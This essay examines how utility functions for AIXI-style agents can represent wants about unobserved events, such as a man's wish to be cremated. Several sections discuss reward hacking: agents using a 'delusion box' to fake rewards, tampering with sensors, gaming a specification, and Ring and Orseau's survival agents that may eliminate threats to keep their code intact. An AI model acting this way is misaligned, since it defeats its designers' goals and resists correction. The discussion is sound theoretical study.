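Wyeth and Hutter also offer a different interpretation of the missing probability. When a program stops printing, the hypothesis may merely have run out of predictions, just as a ten-day weather forecast does not imply that the world will end after ten days. On this view, the agent does not know how the missing probability is distributed over the possible continuations. It considers every possible distribution and values each policy by the lowest expected utility that results. This amounts to assuming that the worst possible continuation follows wherever the predictions stop. The formula for this calculation is called a Choquet integral.

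If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations then give the same values. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the values differ. An agent that always chooses action 2 is guaranteed at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at each step for which the predictions continue, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The total is 4/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. The table compares these values with those after a designer subtracts 1 from both rewards.

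| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Meaning of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

If missing probability means death, subtracting 1 reverses the agent's choice. If missing probability means ignorance, the agent expects the worst continuation. Subtracting 1 lowers the value of that continuation along with everything else, so action 2 stays ahead by 1/3. Making all rewards negative would therefore not cause this agent to seek an end to its predictions.

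Which interpretation is better depends on what happens when a program stops producing output. If the agent dies, its expectation of a reward of 1 per step afterwards is wrong. If a hypothesis has only stopped making predictions, treating that as death makes the agent too cautious in the perilous environment. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and Wyeth calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the work. Their alternative has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below, which is not generally possible when finite histories can have any utility. But they accept that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism.

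### Two worlds with the same life in them

Neither interpretation can represent Zed's wish. Suppose he signs the funeral contract and dies. In one world the firm cremates him, while in another a fire destroys its premises the day after his death and other people bury him. His complete history, h, is the same in both worlds, including when it ends, so any utility function u of that history assigns both worlds the value u(h).

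This argument does not depend on assumptions about rewards, discounting or how Zed forms his beliefs. It applies whether death counts as endless zero reward, each finite history has its own utility, or the missing future is treated as the worst possible continuation, because in all three cases the theorist calculates the value of the death from h. Wyeth and Hutter's framework can rank a peaceful death at ninety above an accident at thirty because the lives before them differ, but it cannot rank deaths by what happens afterwards. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) similarly complains that functions of the full history take no account of what is going on outside the agent.

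A defender might reply that the agent can at least have beliefs about the world after its death. Commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* disagree about this. One thinks that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without the agent. Another replies that a program can model a whole universe, including times when the agent isn't there. This seems right, since a program could go on calculating what happens to Zed's body after it has printed his last observation. But this only gives Zed a belief about his cremation. A utility function that takes h as its input can't use anything the program calculates after that last observation.

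A theorist could also extend the history past death. In Martin and colleagues' version of death as a permanent state, the agent receives the same observation forever, and they note that it doesn't matter which one. If the theorist let those observations vary so that they showed Zed's funeral, a utility function could prefer cremation to burial. But Zed will not see his funeral. These entries in the history would be facts about the world that the theorist had labelled as observations, so the function would no longer depend only on what Zed observes.

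The utility function could instead give a high number to every history in which Zed signs a reliable contract. An agent with this function might well sign. The function would still give the two worlds the same value, so the burial would count as no loss if Zed had signed.

Someone who denies posthumous harm may accept this result if the function is meant to measure Zed's welfare. But the function leaves out the cremation, so it doesn't fully describe what he is trying to bring about.

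### Agents that only want to survive

Ring and Orseau also study a second version of their model, which keeps the delusion box but makes the agent mortal. The inner environment stores the agent's code and can rewrite it, and an outside device runs whatever code is stored there. The agent dies, in effect, when other code replaces its own. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, and argue that the reward-seeker will behave exactly like the survival agent.

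Ring and Orseau's argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box display zeros. The agent knows its environment, and it can fake its reward without losing any real information. While the original code is running, the best policy is to set the box to show a reward of 1. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Ring and Orseau expect something similar in more realistic cases, because an agent that can always give itself the maximum reward can gain nothing more from the world except time to keep doing so.

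Such an agent may be timid. Suppose that whenever the survival agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it would not find out if the danger went away.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also come to resemble survival agents, but using the box conflicts with survival because it hides the dangers around them. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could secure by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but survival alone does not satisfy it because it can keep its code intact and still learn nothing.

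People sometimes give up their lives for others. A mother might see a train coming, push her child off the track and die before she can see whether the child is clear. A reward-seeker with a delusion box would not do this, because it can get the maximum reward at every further step of its life, whatever happens to the child. A reward-seeker without a box might step in front of the train if it expected the child's death to make the rest of its life worth less than zero. But it would escape that future by dying whether or not it pushed the child, so it would have no reason to push.

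Wyeth and Hutter's framework comes closer. Its utility function could assign a very high value to any history that ends with such a push, and an agent with that function would give its life. But the mother's history is the same whether the child lives or the train hits them both, so the function would have to assign both outcomes the same value. It describes someone who wants to have tried to save her child, whereas a mother who does this usually wants the child to live.

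## Whether behaviour can tell the two kinds of goal apart

A mother who wants her child to live and a mother who only wants to have tried to save the child would both push the child off the track, so their behaviour doesn't show which goal each has. If the same holds for other wants about unseen events, a theorist could describe Zed with a function of his history after all, and his choices would give no evidence against that description.

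### Averaging out what the agent cannot see

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) sorts goals by how far from an agent one must look to check whether the agent has achieved them. Making a sensor read 23 is a very local goal. Keeping a room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer is much less so. Shimi later suggested that measuring locality from behaviour would help. John Wentworth replied with a short derivation showing that behaviour alone cannot reveal it. The exchange took place in the comments on Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers rather than directly observes.

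Wentworth divides the variables in an agent's model of the world into observations, X_O, actions, X_A, and latent variables, X_L. The agent's utility function, u(X), can depend on all of them. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. Now define a new function by averaging u over the latent variables:

u′(X_O, X_A) = E[u(X) | X_O, X_A].

The new function takes only observations and actions as inputs, which together make up the agent's history, h. But it leads to exactly the same choices. For any policy π, with trajectories τ that continue after the agent's last action,

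Σₕ P(h | π) · u′(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_τ P(τ | h) · u(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) · u(τ).

The left-hand side groups the possible futures by what the agent sees and does in them, averages the utility within each group, and then averages those results across the groups. The right-hand side averages all the futures at once. The two sides are equal for the same reason that a school's average mark equals the average of its class averages, weighted by class size. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under u and u′, so the best policy is the same under both.

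The derivation assumes that P(τ | h) does not depend on the policy. That is true in the standard model, where the agent chooses each action based only on its history. Once you know everything it saw and did, you learn nothing more about the hidden facts from knowing which policy it was following.

Under Zed's original goal, cremation is worth 10, minus whatever he pays. Averaging over cremation and burial gives the scores he started with: 7 for signing the contract, 3 for doing nothing and 2 for taking the pill. A theorist can keep these three scores and discard the calculation behind them. The resulting list mentions only things Zed does, but anyone who follows it will choose as he does. The pill scores 2 on this list because the formal history records that he took it, even though he forgets.

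Like every function of the history, the list still cannot rank two worlds that differ only after Zed's death. But Zed never chooses between two such worlds, because he chooses between actions, and different actions produce different histories. His choices therefore never reveal this defect.

### Observations without actions

A function of observations alone may be unable to reproduce Zed's choices. Suppose the pill also costs 2 and works instantly, so that from then on Zed sees and feels exactly what he would if he had signed. Under his original goal, the pill is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. To match his preferences, a function would have to score signing above 3 and the pill below 3, but both lead to the same observations, so they must get the same score. If that score is above 3, he will be as willing to take the pill as to sign. If it is below 3, he will do nothing.

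Averaging doesn't help, because the average depends on how likely Zed was to have signed, which depends on the policy the score was supposed to help him choose. If signing and taking the pill were equally likely, the average for those observations would be (7 + 1)/2 = 4. If he had a 90% chance of signing, it would be 6.4.

The failure depends on whether the agent's observations reveal what it did. If the pill left a bitter taste, the observations would differ and the function could penalize the taste. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions take the full history as input, so for a life of limited length they can reproduce the choices of someone who wants to be cremated. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker cannot reproduce those choices because it considers only the rewards it observes.

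### Giving the scores to somebody else

The averaged function has the agent's beliefs built into it. This makes no difference as long as the same agent uses it with the same model of the world. But suppose Zed falls ill and asks his executor to decide about the contract for him. She knows the firm is a fraud, so the chance of cremation is 30% whether or not she signs.

| What Zed gives the executor | Score for signing | Score for doing nothing | What she does |
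|---|---|---|---|
| The list of scores | 7 | 3 | Signs |
| The original goal | 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Nothing |

The executor can't correct the list, because it doesn't show which beliefs went into it. A man who valued cremation at 18, and thought its chance was one half with the contract and one sixth without, would have the same scores as Zed, namely 7, 3 and 2. Suppose an honest firm offers certain cremation at a price of 12. The offer is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to Zed, so the executor should refuse it. For the other man it is worth 18 − 12 = 6, which is more than the 3 he gets from doing nothing, so she should accept.

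*Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses a similar ambiguity in poker. Alice may call a bet because she wants money and expects to win, or because she loves her opponent, Bob, and expects to lose to him. The post concedes that this uncertainty may not last beyond that one situation. Further choices could also distinguish Zed from the man who values cremation at 18, for instance if someone offered them both contracts at odds they trusted. But further choices cannot distinguish Zed's original goal from its average as long as he keeps the same model, because the average covers every history the model allows.

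Ordinary learning doesn't tell the two kinds of goal apart either. If Zed's model allows for a newspaper report that exposes the firm, then one possible history is that he reads the report and signs anyway. The averaged function gives that history a score of 1, so Zed would refuse to sign. The list misleads the executor because what she knows is not part of his history.

### When the model changes

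The same thing can happen to Zed without an executor. Suppose his model gave zero probability to the firm being a fraud. Ordinary updating can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence, so if a friend convinces him that he should have considered fraud, he has to replace the model. If he still went by the old scores, he would sign.

A utility function of the world has a different problem when the model changes, because the theorist has to translate it into the new model. Some firms dissolve bodies in an alkaline solution and call it water cremation. If Zed's old model had no such process, he has to decide whether it counts as cremation. One review of *The Pointers Problem* compares this kind of translation to Peter de Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which an agent changes its account of what the world contains. Sometimes nothing in the new model corresponds to what the agent wanted,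 as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and the new model has no ghosts. The list of scores needs no translation, since signing is the same action in both models, but its numbers are out of date.

Another difference appears when Zed dies, because his history is then complete and nobody can change the value that a function of it assigns. Suppose he signed with an honest firm, but its premises burned down the day after he died. His executor could raise the chance of cremation from 30% to 90% by hiring another firm. The list gives 7 either way, so it gives her no reason to act. Under the original goal, hiring the firm is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A theorist could write a new list for the executor by averaging over what she doesn't know, but would need Zed's original goal to do it.

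### Wants that no choice can affect

Zed can influence his cremation, but Wentworth points out that people also care about strangers whose lives they will never influence. Suppose an agent's utility is a part that depends on things it can affect, plus w × H, where H is the happiness of such strangers and w is how much the agent cares about it. No action changes H, so w × H adds the same expected amount to every policy and cannot affect which one is best. The agent would therefore make the same choices whether it wished these strangers well (w = 1), was indifferent to them (w = 0) or hoped they were miserable (w = −5).

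This also explains how people can care about far more than they ever think about. If an agent's utility is a sum with one term for each person, and a decision affects only one of them, the agent can compare its options using only that person's term, without calculating the total.

An observer could look for indirect signs of concern, such as donations, votes, or time spent looking for ways to help. These are evidence of concern only for people the agent thinks it might affect, even slightly. An observer couldn't use them to detect a woman's hope that her great-grandmother had a happy childhood, because nothing the woman does now can change that childhood.

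### What Zed's case can still test

Zed's choices under one fixed model cannot show that a function of the world describes him better than a function of his history. But we can still ask what his goal is about, and what should happen to it when beliefs change. For example, what would Zed want the executor to do if she discovered the fraud? If he would want her to save the money, the list was a poor statement of his goal. Another man, who had promised his wife that he would sign, might want the executor to sign regardless of what she knew about the firm, in which case his goal would be about an action.

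Shimi takes a related test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. It would work the same way in each place, which is a reason to say that its goal concerns only its sensor. If the device also had a camera, knew its location and could reason about what it saw, it would notice the change, and Dennett thinks its goal would then be much more plausibly about heat in a particular room. Because this test changes the agent's connection to the world, it can reveal differences that watching the thermostat in one room would not.

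One commenter on *Locality of goals* objects that there are no goals about the environment, because a system can check only its inputs, internal state and outputs. The system can indeed check only those things, but its goal can also guide someone who can check more. Zed will never know whether he was cremated, but his executor will, and he can have a view about what she should do in either case.

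The difference matters most when a helper knows more than the person it is helping. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns a person's values by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news, because it treats the rankings as if the person had known everything it knows.

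Looking inside the agent does not settle the question. A causal influence diagram, a formal tool for describing agents, has separate nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. An investigator must choose whether to draw the utility node as depending on the cremation or only on what Zed sees and does, and both versions predict the same choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) compares tests based on behaviour with tests based on an agent's internal mechanisms, and concludes that neither kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even so, a mechanism that calculates the chance of cremation, and revises its plans when that chance changes, would be some evidence that the goal concerns cremation.

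### If only choices give preferences their content

Some economists would say there is no difference here to discover. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics" in 2008. According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), they hold that an economic theory's content is only what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are equivalent in every respect. On this view, "Zed wants to be cremated" and "Zed values signing at 7" are two ways of writing down the same preference.

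Economists already accept something like this about a utility function's zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. Most would see no sense in asking whether u or 2u + 5 is the correct function. Dietrich and List use this example and agree that little depends on the answer.

Dietrich and List reject the general claim because it confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The evidence can also grow, as it did in physics when researchers detected particles that had once been purely theoretical. Dietrich and List see no reason to limit economics to evidence from choices when people can also say what they want. Zed might write in his will that he wants to be cremated, and he could explain why.

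The comparison with zero points and units also fails in Zed's case. A theorist who doubles every utility and adds 5 can recover the original function. Averaging can't be reversed, because Zed and the man who valued cremation at 18 end up with the same three scores. The original goal and the average also differ on which action is best when combined with someone else's beliefs, whereas doubling and adding 5 never changes which action is best.

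Choices are hard to interpret without knowing the person's beliefs. According to *Objects of revealed preference*, a person who prefers apples to bananas may still take the banana if they think the apple is made of wax. Someone who only suspects this may take either, depending on how strongly they suspect it. Similarly, unless Zed thinks the firm will probably cremate him, his signature isn't evidence that he wants to be cremated.

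*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that, in response to such objections, economists must take some account of mental states when they describe the options, but can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. A theorist who does this can describe Zed's options as chances of cremation at various prices. Zed would pay 2 for a 90% chance but not for a 30% chance, which shows that he doesn't simply want a signature. The theorist can draw this conclusion only by including cremation among the outcomes, which a function of the history does not do.

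In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Clarke argues against the mentalists that if mental states are defined by what they do, claims about them reduce to claims about how people respond to inputs. Zed's two descriptions can still differ on this view. If he would tear up the contract once convinced of a fraud that his old model ruled out, that is also a response to an input, and a man who followed the old list would not respond that way. Someone who thinks preferences are only dispositions to choose can therefore accept the distinction, provided that those dispositions include how a person would choose after his model changed.

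Such a theorist may even have a reason to prefer the original goal. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that revealed-preference explanations work by unifying many choices and need not identify their causes. The original goal, which values cremation at 10, accounts for Zed's scores under both his own beliefs and the executor's. A theorist who used only averaged functions would need a new one for each set of beliefs, and the functions would not explain why they were related.

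The woman who hopes her great-grandmother was happy is a harder case for this view. A theorist could ask whether she would press a button that gave the child a better life, but she knows that no button can change the past. Her answer would describe what she would do if she believed something she regards as impossible. If the theorist counts that as a disposition to choose, her hope has some content. If not, the theorist has to say that she has no preference here, although she could sincerely say that she does.

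## Goals defined on the state of the world

The woman who hopes that her great-grandmother had a happy childhood never observed it, but she can have beliefs about it and judge how good it probably was. Hibbard proposed giving artificial agents goals of this kind, which he called model-based utility functions. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs while they were out of sight. He couldn't hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them wrong. He can still watch a film, because it changes only his beliefs about a make-believe world.

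### From a history to a hidden state

Hibbard's agent works out the utility of a history h in three steps:

1. It finds the most probable model of its environment. Each candidate model q is a program that can include chance events, and shorter programs have a higher prior probability ρ(q). The agent picks the q with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h.
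2. It uses that model to calculate P(z | h, q), the probability of each possible history z of the model's hidden states.
3. It averages a utility function of both histories over the possibilities: u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

For the first step, suppose a model shows 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second model, which shows each number half the time, gives them 0.125. If the second model's program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent prefers it until there is more evidence. For the third step, suppose the chosen model gives a 90% chance that the dogs are well, worth 1, and a 10% chance that they are ill, worth 0. The history then has a utility of 0.9.

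The agent compares actions using u(h), as Ring and Orseau's agents do. Formally, u is still a function of the history, and the third step is the same kind of averaging that Wentworth used to remove latent variables. But the designer writes only u_q(h, z), and the agent recalculates the average when it learns a new model. If Zed's goal took this form and he learned that the funeral firm was a fraud, his score for signing would fall, as long as his utility function could still identify cremation in the new model.

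In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard specifies that the agent learns its model from its history so far and uses that one model to score every future it considers. Otherwise, the agent might plan to collect misleading evidence for a model in which things were going well.

### Why false observations don't help

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Switch s comes on if exactly one of r and v was on and otherwise goes off, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. The agent sees s and v but never r. At each step, it gets a utility of 1 if it guesses r correctly and 0 otherwise. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees of s and v with any values it chooses.

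The agent spends a training period learning how the switches work. Apart from the 1% exceptions, s and v usually repeat a seven-step pattern. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers that there is a third. It also learns that r always equals the previous value of s, so it can guess r correctly every time as long as it keeps watching.

Using the box does not change r. The agent's actions are in its history, so it knows that it chose the values on display and learns nothing from them. While it uses the box, it has to predict r by running its model forward from the last real observation, without seeing any exceptions. Eight steps after that observation, its best guess is right about 96% of the time, and this falls to about 72% after 71 steps. In the long run its guesses are no better than chance, so it does not use the box.

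In Hibbard's other example, the agent can see a switch and has to predict its value. The switch takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that watches the switch predicts correctly on the other three steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box always on, the average is 0.5.

Hibbard's general explanation for these results is that the agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden state to increase its utility. That is true in both examples because the agent has to match its action to the state, but it is not true for every goal. For example, an agent that wants the dogs to be well but can do nothing for them gains nothing by looking in the kitchen. Looking would move its estimate from 0.9 to either 1 or 0, but the average of those results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.9. Hibbard notes a similar exception for a world without chance events,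 where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without watching. In such cases the agent has no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

Defining utility on the state of the world does not always remove the motive for self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares two kinds of agent to people offered Nozick's experience machine. An agent that maximizes observed reward would enter the machine, while one that maximizes a utility function of the state would not. The paper proves that the second agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function ignores the state of its sensors. This condition is necessary because sensors are part of the world, so a utility function of the state can give its highest value to states in which a sensor reads 1. An agent with that function would tamper with the sensor.

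A hedonist's goal can also be defined on the state of the world, since it concerns the state of a brain, which is part of the world. A world-state utility therefore has to depend on more than what happens in a person's brain to explain why that person refuses the experience machine.

An agent could also try to change what it wants. Hibbard explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife, and his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing them if he were addicted. He proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function if it makes only changes that it counts as strict improvements, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs on code that the environment cannot read or alter. Such an agent judges each proposed change by its current goals. The proof applies to any utility function, so world-state utility has no advantage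 over the reward-seeker's utility in this respect.

### A utility function of the world's program

Mennen's variant of AIXI starts from the observation that two things determine everything that happens: the program the world runs on, and the agent's actions. AIXI already considers every program that fits its past observations, but it uses them only to predict rewards. Mennen replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U(q, a), where q is a program and a is the sequence of actions. For a fixed sequence of actions, the agent's score is

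Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · U(q, a),

where |q| is the program's length in bits and the sum covers the programs that fit the past. The function U has to work out what happens in each program when the agent takes those actions, and decide how good it is.

This agent keeps all the programs that fit, whereas Hibbard's keeps only the most probable model, and this can change Zed's decision. Suppose programs with 60% of the weight contain an honest firm, programs with 40% contain a fraudulent one, and the contract costs 4 instead of 2. Signing then gives a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 chance of cremation, worth 6.6 − 4 = 2.6, so Zed does better by doing nothing, which is worth 3. If he kept only the most probable model, he would be sure that the firm was honest, value signing at 9 − 4 = 5, and sign. He could avoid this mistake only if the firm's honesty were a matter of chance within that model.

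*Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, a follow-up to Mennen's post, explains its title with an example in which designers want an agent to rescue a damsel in distress. They give high utility to the histories they associate with a rescue, but the agent plays Super Mario instead, which has a princess to save. If the utility function were defined on programs rather than histories, the designers could give a low value to any world in which the only princess is in a video game.

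Anja, whose earlier proposal Mennen was answering, objected that Mennen's new function prevents self-delusion only if its designer can specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box. Mennen replied that AIXI considers both a given program and another that sends the agent the same observations while doing something else in the background. This addresses whether the agent can represent the difference, but Anja's objection was that someone must write a function that detects it.

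### What caring about a funeral requires

Hibbard and Mennen wanted to stop agents from deluding themselves. Formalizing Zed's wish also requires that his model of the world continue past his last observation and that his utility function count what happens then. The agent's horizon, or its discounting of the future, must therefore be based on time in the world rather than the number of steps the agent has left.

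Suppose Zed will die on day 10, his funeral is on day 14, and he discounts the future by 1% a day. If the sum runs over world time, cremation is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 8.7 to him today. The contract raises the chance of cremation by 60 percentage points, so the contract is worth about 5.2 even without the comfort, and he should pay 2 for it. If the sum includes only days on which he acts or observes, it stops at day 10, so the cremation is worth nothing and he should not buy the contract.

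Hibbard's definition fails this test. The histories of hidden states that his agent considers end when its history of actions and observations does, so none reaches day 14. His agent also receives utility once per step of its own life.

A theorist would repair the definition by letting the hidden states continue after Zed's history ends. The model requires an action at every step, so the theorist must also decide what input to give it after the agent dies. A comment on *Save the princess* considers an agent about to drop a rock on its own head, and suggests that the agent could predict how its output channel will behave as a physical object. The agent would then predict no output after the rock falls.

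Mennen gives two versions, which differ on this point. The version for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps counts only programs that deliver all m observations. It therefore excludes any program in which Zed dies early and his observations stop, whatever happens to his body. The version for an unlimited lifetime requires a program to match only the observations received so far, so it keeps programs in which Zed dies. Mennen also imposes a continuity condition similar to Wyeth and Hutter's, but it limits only the importance of late actions, so an event a century after Zed's death can still count in full.

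The unlimited version still has a gap. Its utility function takes an endless sequence of actions, but the agent chooses each one in response to the observations so far, so the actions stop when the observations do. The theorist can treat the missing actions as silence, or consider programs that keep sending a dead agent blank observations and ignore its replies.

| Definition | Does it include events after the last observation? | Can it rank cremation above burial? |
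|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | No, the hidden states end with the history | No |
| Mennen, fixed lifetime | Only in programs that deliver every planned observation first | Only if Zed does not die early |
| Mennen, unlimited lifetime | Yes | Yes, once the theorist says what replaces a dead agent's actions |

Even a model that continues past Zed's death may be wrong about his funeral. In the example of the three switches, the agent discovers r because r affects what it sees later. Zed's funeral affects nothing he will ever see, and it appears in his model only because the rules that explain what he has seen, such as other people's funerals and firms that keep their contracts, also imply something about his own. Another comment on *Save the princess* makes the general point that AIXI selects models for how well they predict observations, and that a model can predict them well while misrepresenting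 whatever the utility function is about. Zed has good evidence about what usually happens to the dead, but an agent that had never seen anything happen to another agent's remains would have to rely almost entirely on which programs were shortest.

### States and histories

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* defines utility on a single state, the one that follows the agent's action. Hibbard's and Mennen's utility functions can depend on a sequence of states. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits either choice, so restricting outcomes to momentary states is a further assumption, and it can make sensible behaviour look irrational. For example, a man who walks to the park and back ends up where he started, only more tired. His effort looks wasted if only the final state counts, even though the walk itself may be exactly what he wanted.

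States can also lose information about the past. Suppose switch s is on, r is off and v is on. The usual rule then leaves s on, turns r on and turns v off. If v had been off instead, the 1% exception would have produced the same result. Afterwards, the three switches don't show whether v was on.

The same could happen with Zed's wish. In one world he asks for cremation and in another for burial, and his survivors cremate him in both. Centuries later his letters have rotted, everyone who knew him is dead, and the two worlds are in the same state. A function of that state gives both worlds the same value, although his wish was fulfilled only in the first.

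A theorist could instead assign a value to the state at each moment and add up the results. This works if Zed's letter still exists on the day of the funeral, because the function can reward a state that contains both a cremation and a letter asking for one. But suppose the letter is lost and everybody forgets what he wanted before the funeral, and the undertaker picks a method at random. There are now four possible worlds:

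- Zed asks for cremation and gets it.
- Zed asks for burial and gets it.
- Zed asks for cremation and gets burial.
- Zed asks for burial and gets cremation.

The two worlds in which he gets his wish together contain one request for cremation, one request for burial, one cremation and one burial. The two worlds in which he doesn't get his wish contain the same. Any sum of values for separate moments therefore gives each pair the same total. But a function that gives 1 to a fulfilled wish and 0 to an unfulfilled one must give the first pair a total of 2 and the second pair 0, so it has to evaluate the request and the funeral together.

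Judgments about wills and promises depend on histories for the same reason. A niece may own a house because her aunt left it to her, or because she forged the will and burned the original. Once the evidence is gone, the present state of the world may be the same in both cases, but the aunt's wishes were followed in only one.

If the laws of physics never destroy information, no two pasts lead to exactly the same state, and Zed's request remains encoded in some scattered arrangement of particles that a function of the state could in principle decode. The theorist could also add a record of all past events to the state. Either way, the function would evaluate the world's history through a record of it. A utility function defined on world histories evaluates the history directly, whether or not any record survives.

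### An accurate model and a specified goal

A utility function on world histories can rank Zed's cremation above his burial, and Molly's life in the real world above her twin Polly's life in the machine. If both women want to visit Japan, only Molly gets there.

Hibbard's u(h) cannot make that second comparison. Molly and Polly have the same history, so they arrive at the same most probable model, in which they have been to Japan, and u(h) gives both lives the same value. The values differ only if we apply the inner function, u_q(h, z), to what really happened instead of to Polly's model. Hibbard says that an agent's utility would ideally come from the actual state of its environment, but that this is impossible, so the agent has to use its model. Polly's goal is to visit Japan, and her model only gives her an estimate of whether she has.

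An agent with this kind of goal can therefore fail badly if its model is wrong. In Hibbard's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Better observations would correct that mistake, but all of Polly's observations come from the machine.

The designer also has to say which part of the model matters. In chess this is easy, because the designer knows the rules in advance and can describe a winning position. For an agent that must learn how its world works, Hibbard suggests writing a specification that the agent later matches to something in its model. With the three switches, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out r. This specification would fail if there were two unobserved switches or none. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the specification might include his name, address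 and photograph, and the agent would also have to recognize health. If the agent finds no match, perhaps because the thing described doesn't exist, it may fail or keep searching.

Mennen's function is harder to write because it has to recognize a cremation in any program that could be running the world, including programs that contain nothing like atoms or fire. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out a similar difficulty with neural networks, because designers may not be able to read their internal representations. Zed can leave this work to his executor, who knows what a cremation is. An artificial agent's designer might try an easier specification, such as smoke from the crematorium's chimney. The agent could then get the maximum score by burning tyres there, even if Zed's body were buried.

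## Wants whose objects may not exist or can never be confirmed

Zed's executor knows what to look for, because cremations exist and she can find out whether one took place. But a person may want something for a soul, and there may be no souls. Another may want a grave never to be disturbed, which nobody can confirm however long they wait.

### Happy ghosts and prayers for a soul

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* begins with two claims that are hard to reconcile: people want things to be true, not just to seem true, and what they want is a latent variable in their own model of the world. That variable can't be a complete physical description, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. If a man values the happiness of ghosts, he wants ghosts to actually be happy, and it is unclear what a helper should do for him if there are no ghosts. Wentworth calls it a "type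 error" to talk about such values being satisfied in the real world, using the programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a name.

A helper who uses the man's model will make his mistakes, but one who uses a better model may find nothing in it that the man's utility function applies to. Some concepts avoid this problem. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien could notice that studying one tree reveals something about others. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine", however, probably correspond to nothing.

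The man's wish doesn't determine what value a world without ghosts should have. There are at least three ways to write it as a function:

- The total happiness of all ghosts. With no ghosts the total is 0, which is better than a world of miserable ghosts and worse than a world of happy ones.
- The average happiness of all ghosts. With no ghosts this is 0 divided by 0, which has no value.
- 1 if every ghost is happy and 0 otherwise. With no ghosts the value is 1, because no ghost is unhappy.

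The same difficulty affects some wants about the time after death. Suppose Agnes leaves money for prayers to speed her soul to heaven, but souls don't exist. The literature on the pointers problem doesn't discuss such a case, but the definitions allow three verdicts.

| Verdict on Agnes's want | Does it matter to this want whether people say the prayers? | Does the want count as a loss for her? |
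|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | No | Yes |
| Void | No | No |
| Satisfied in a revised sense | Yes | Only if nobody says them |

Read literally, the desire-frustration account implies that Agnes's want was frustrated, because she wanted the prayers to speed her soul and they didn't. But this verdict depends on how her want is worded. If there is no soul, "her soul is at peace" is false, but "her soul is not suffering" is true. Agnes would probably have seen little difference between wanting the first and wanting the second.

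Treating the want as void avoids this, since both wordings assume that she has a soul. The theorist must then decide how to count a void want. Suppose Agnes thinks there is a 30% chance that she has a soul, values the prayers at 10 if she does, and would have to pay 5 for them. If the prayers make no difference in a world without souls, they are worth 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −2, and she should keep her money. If the theorist instead ignores the worlds in which the want is void, the prayers are worth 10 − 5 = 5, and she should pay. That can't be right, because she pays the 5 in every world. Ignoring the void worlds would be right only if she got her money back in them, as bettors do when a race is cancelled.

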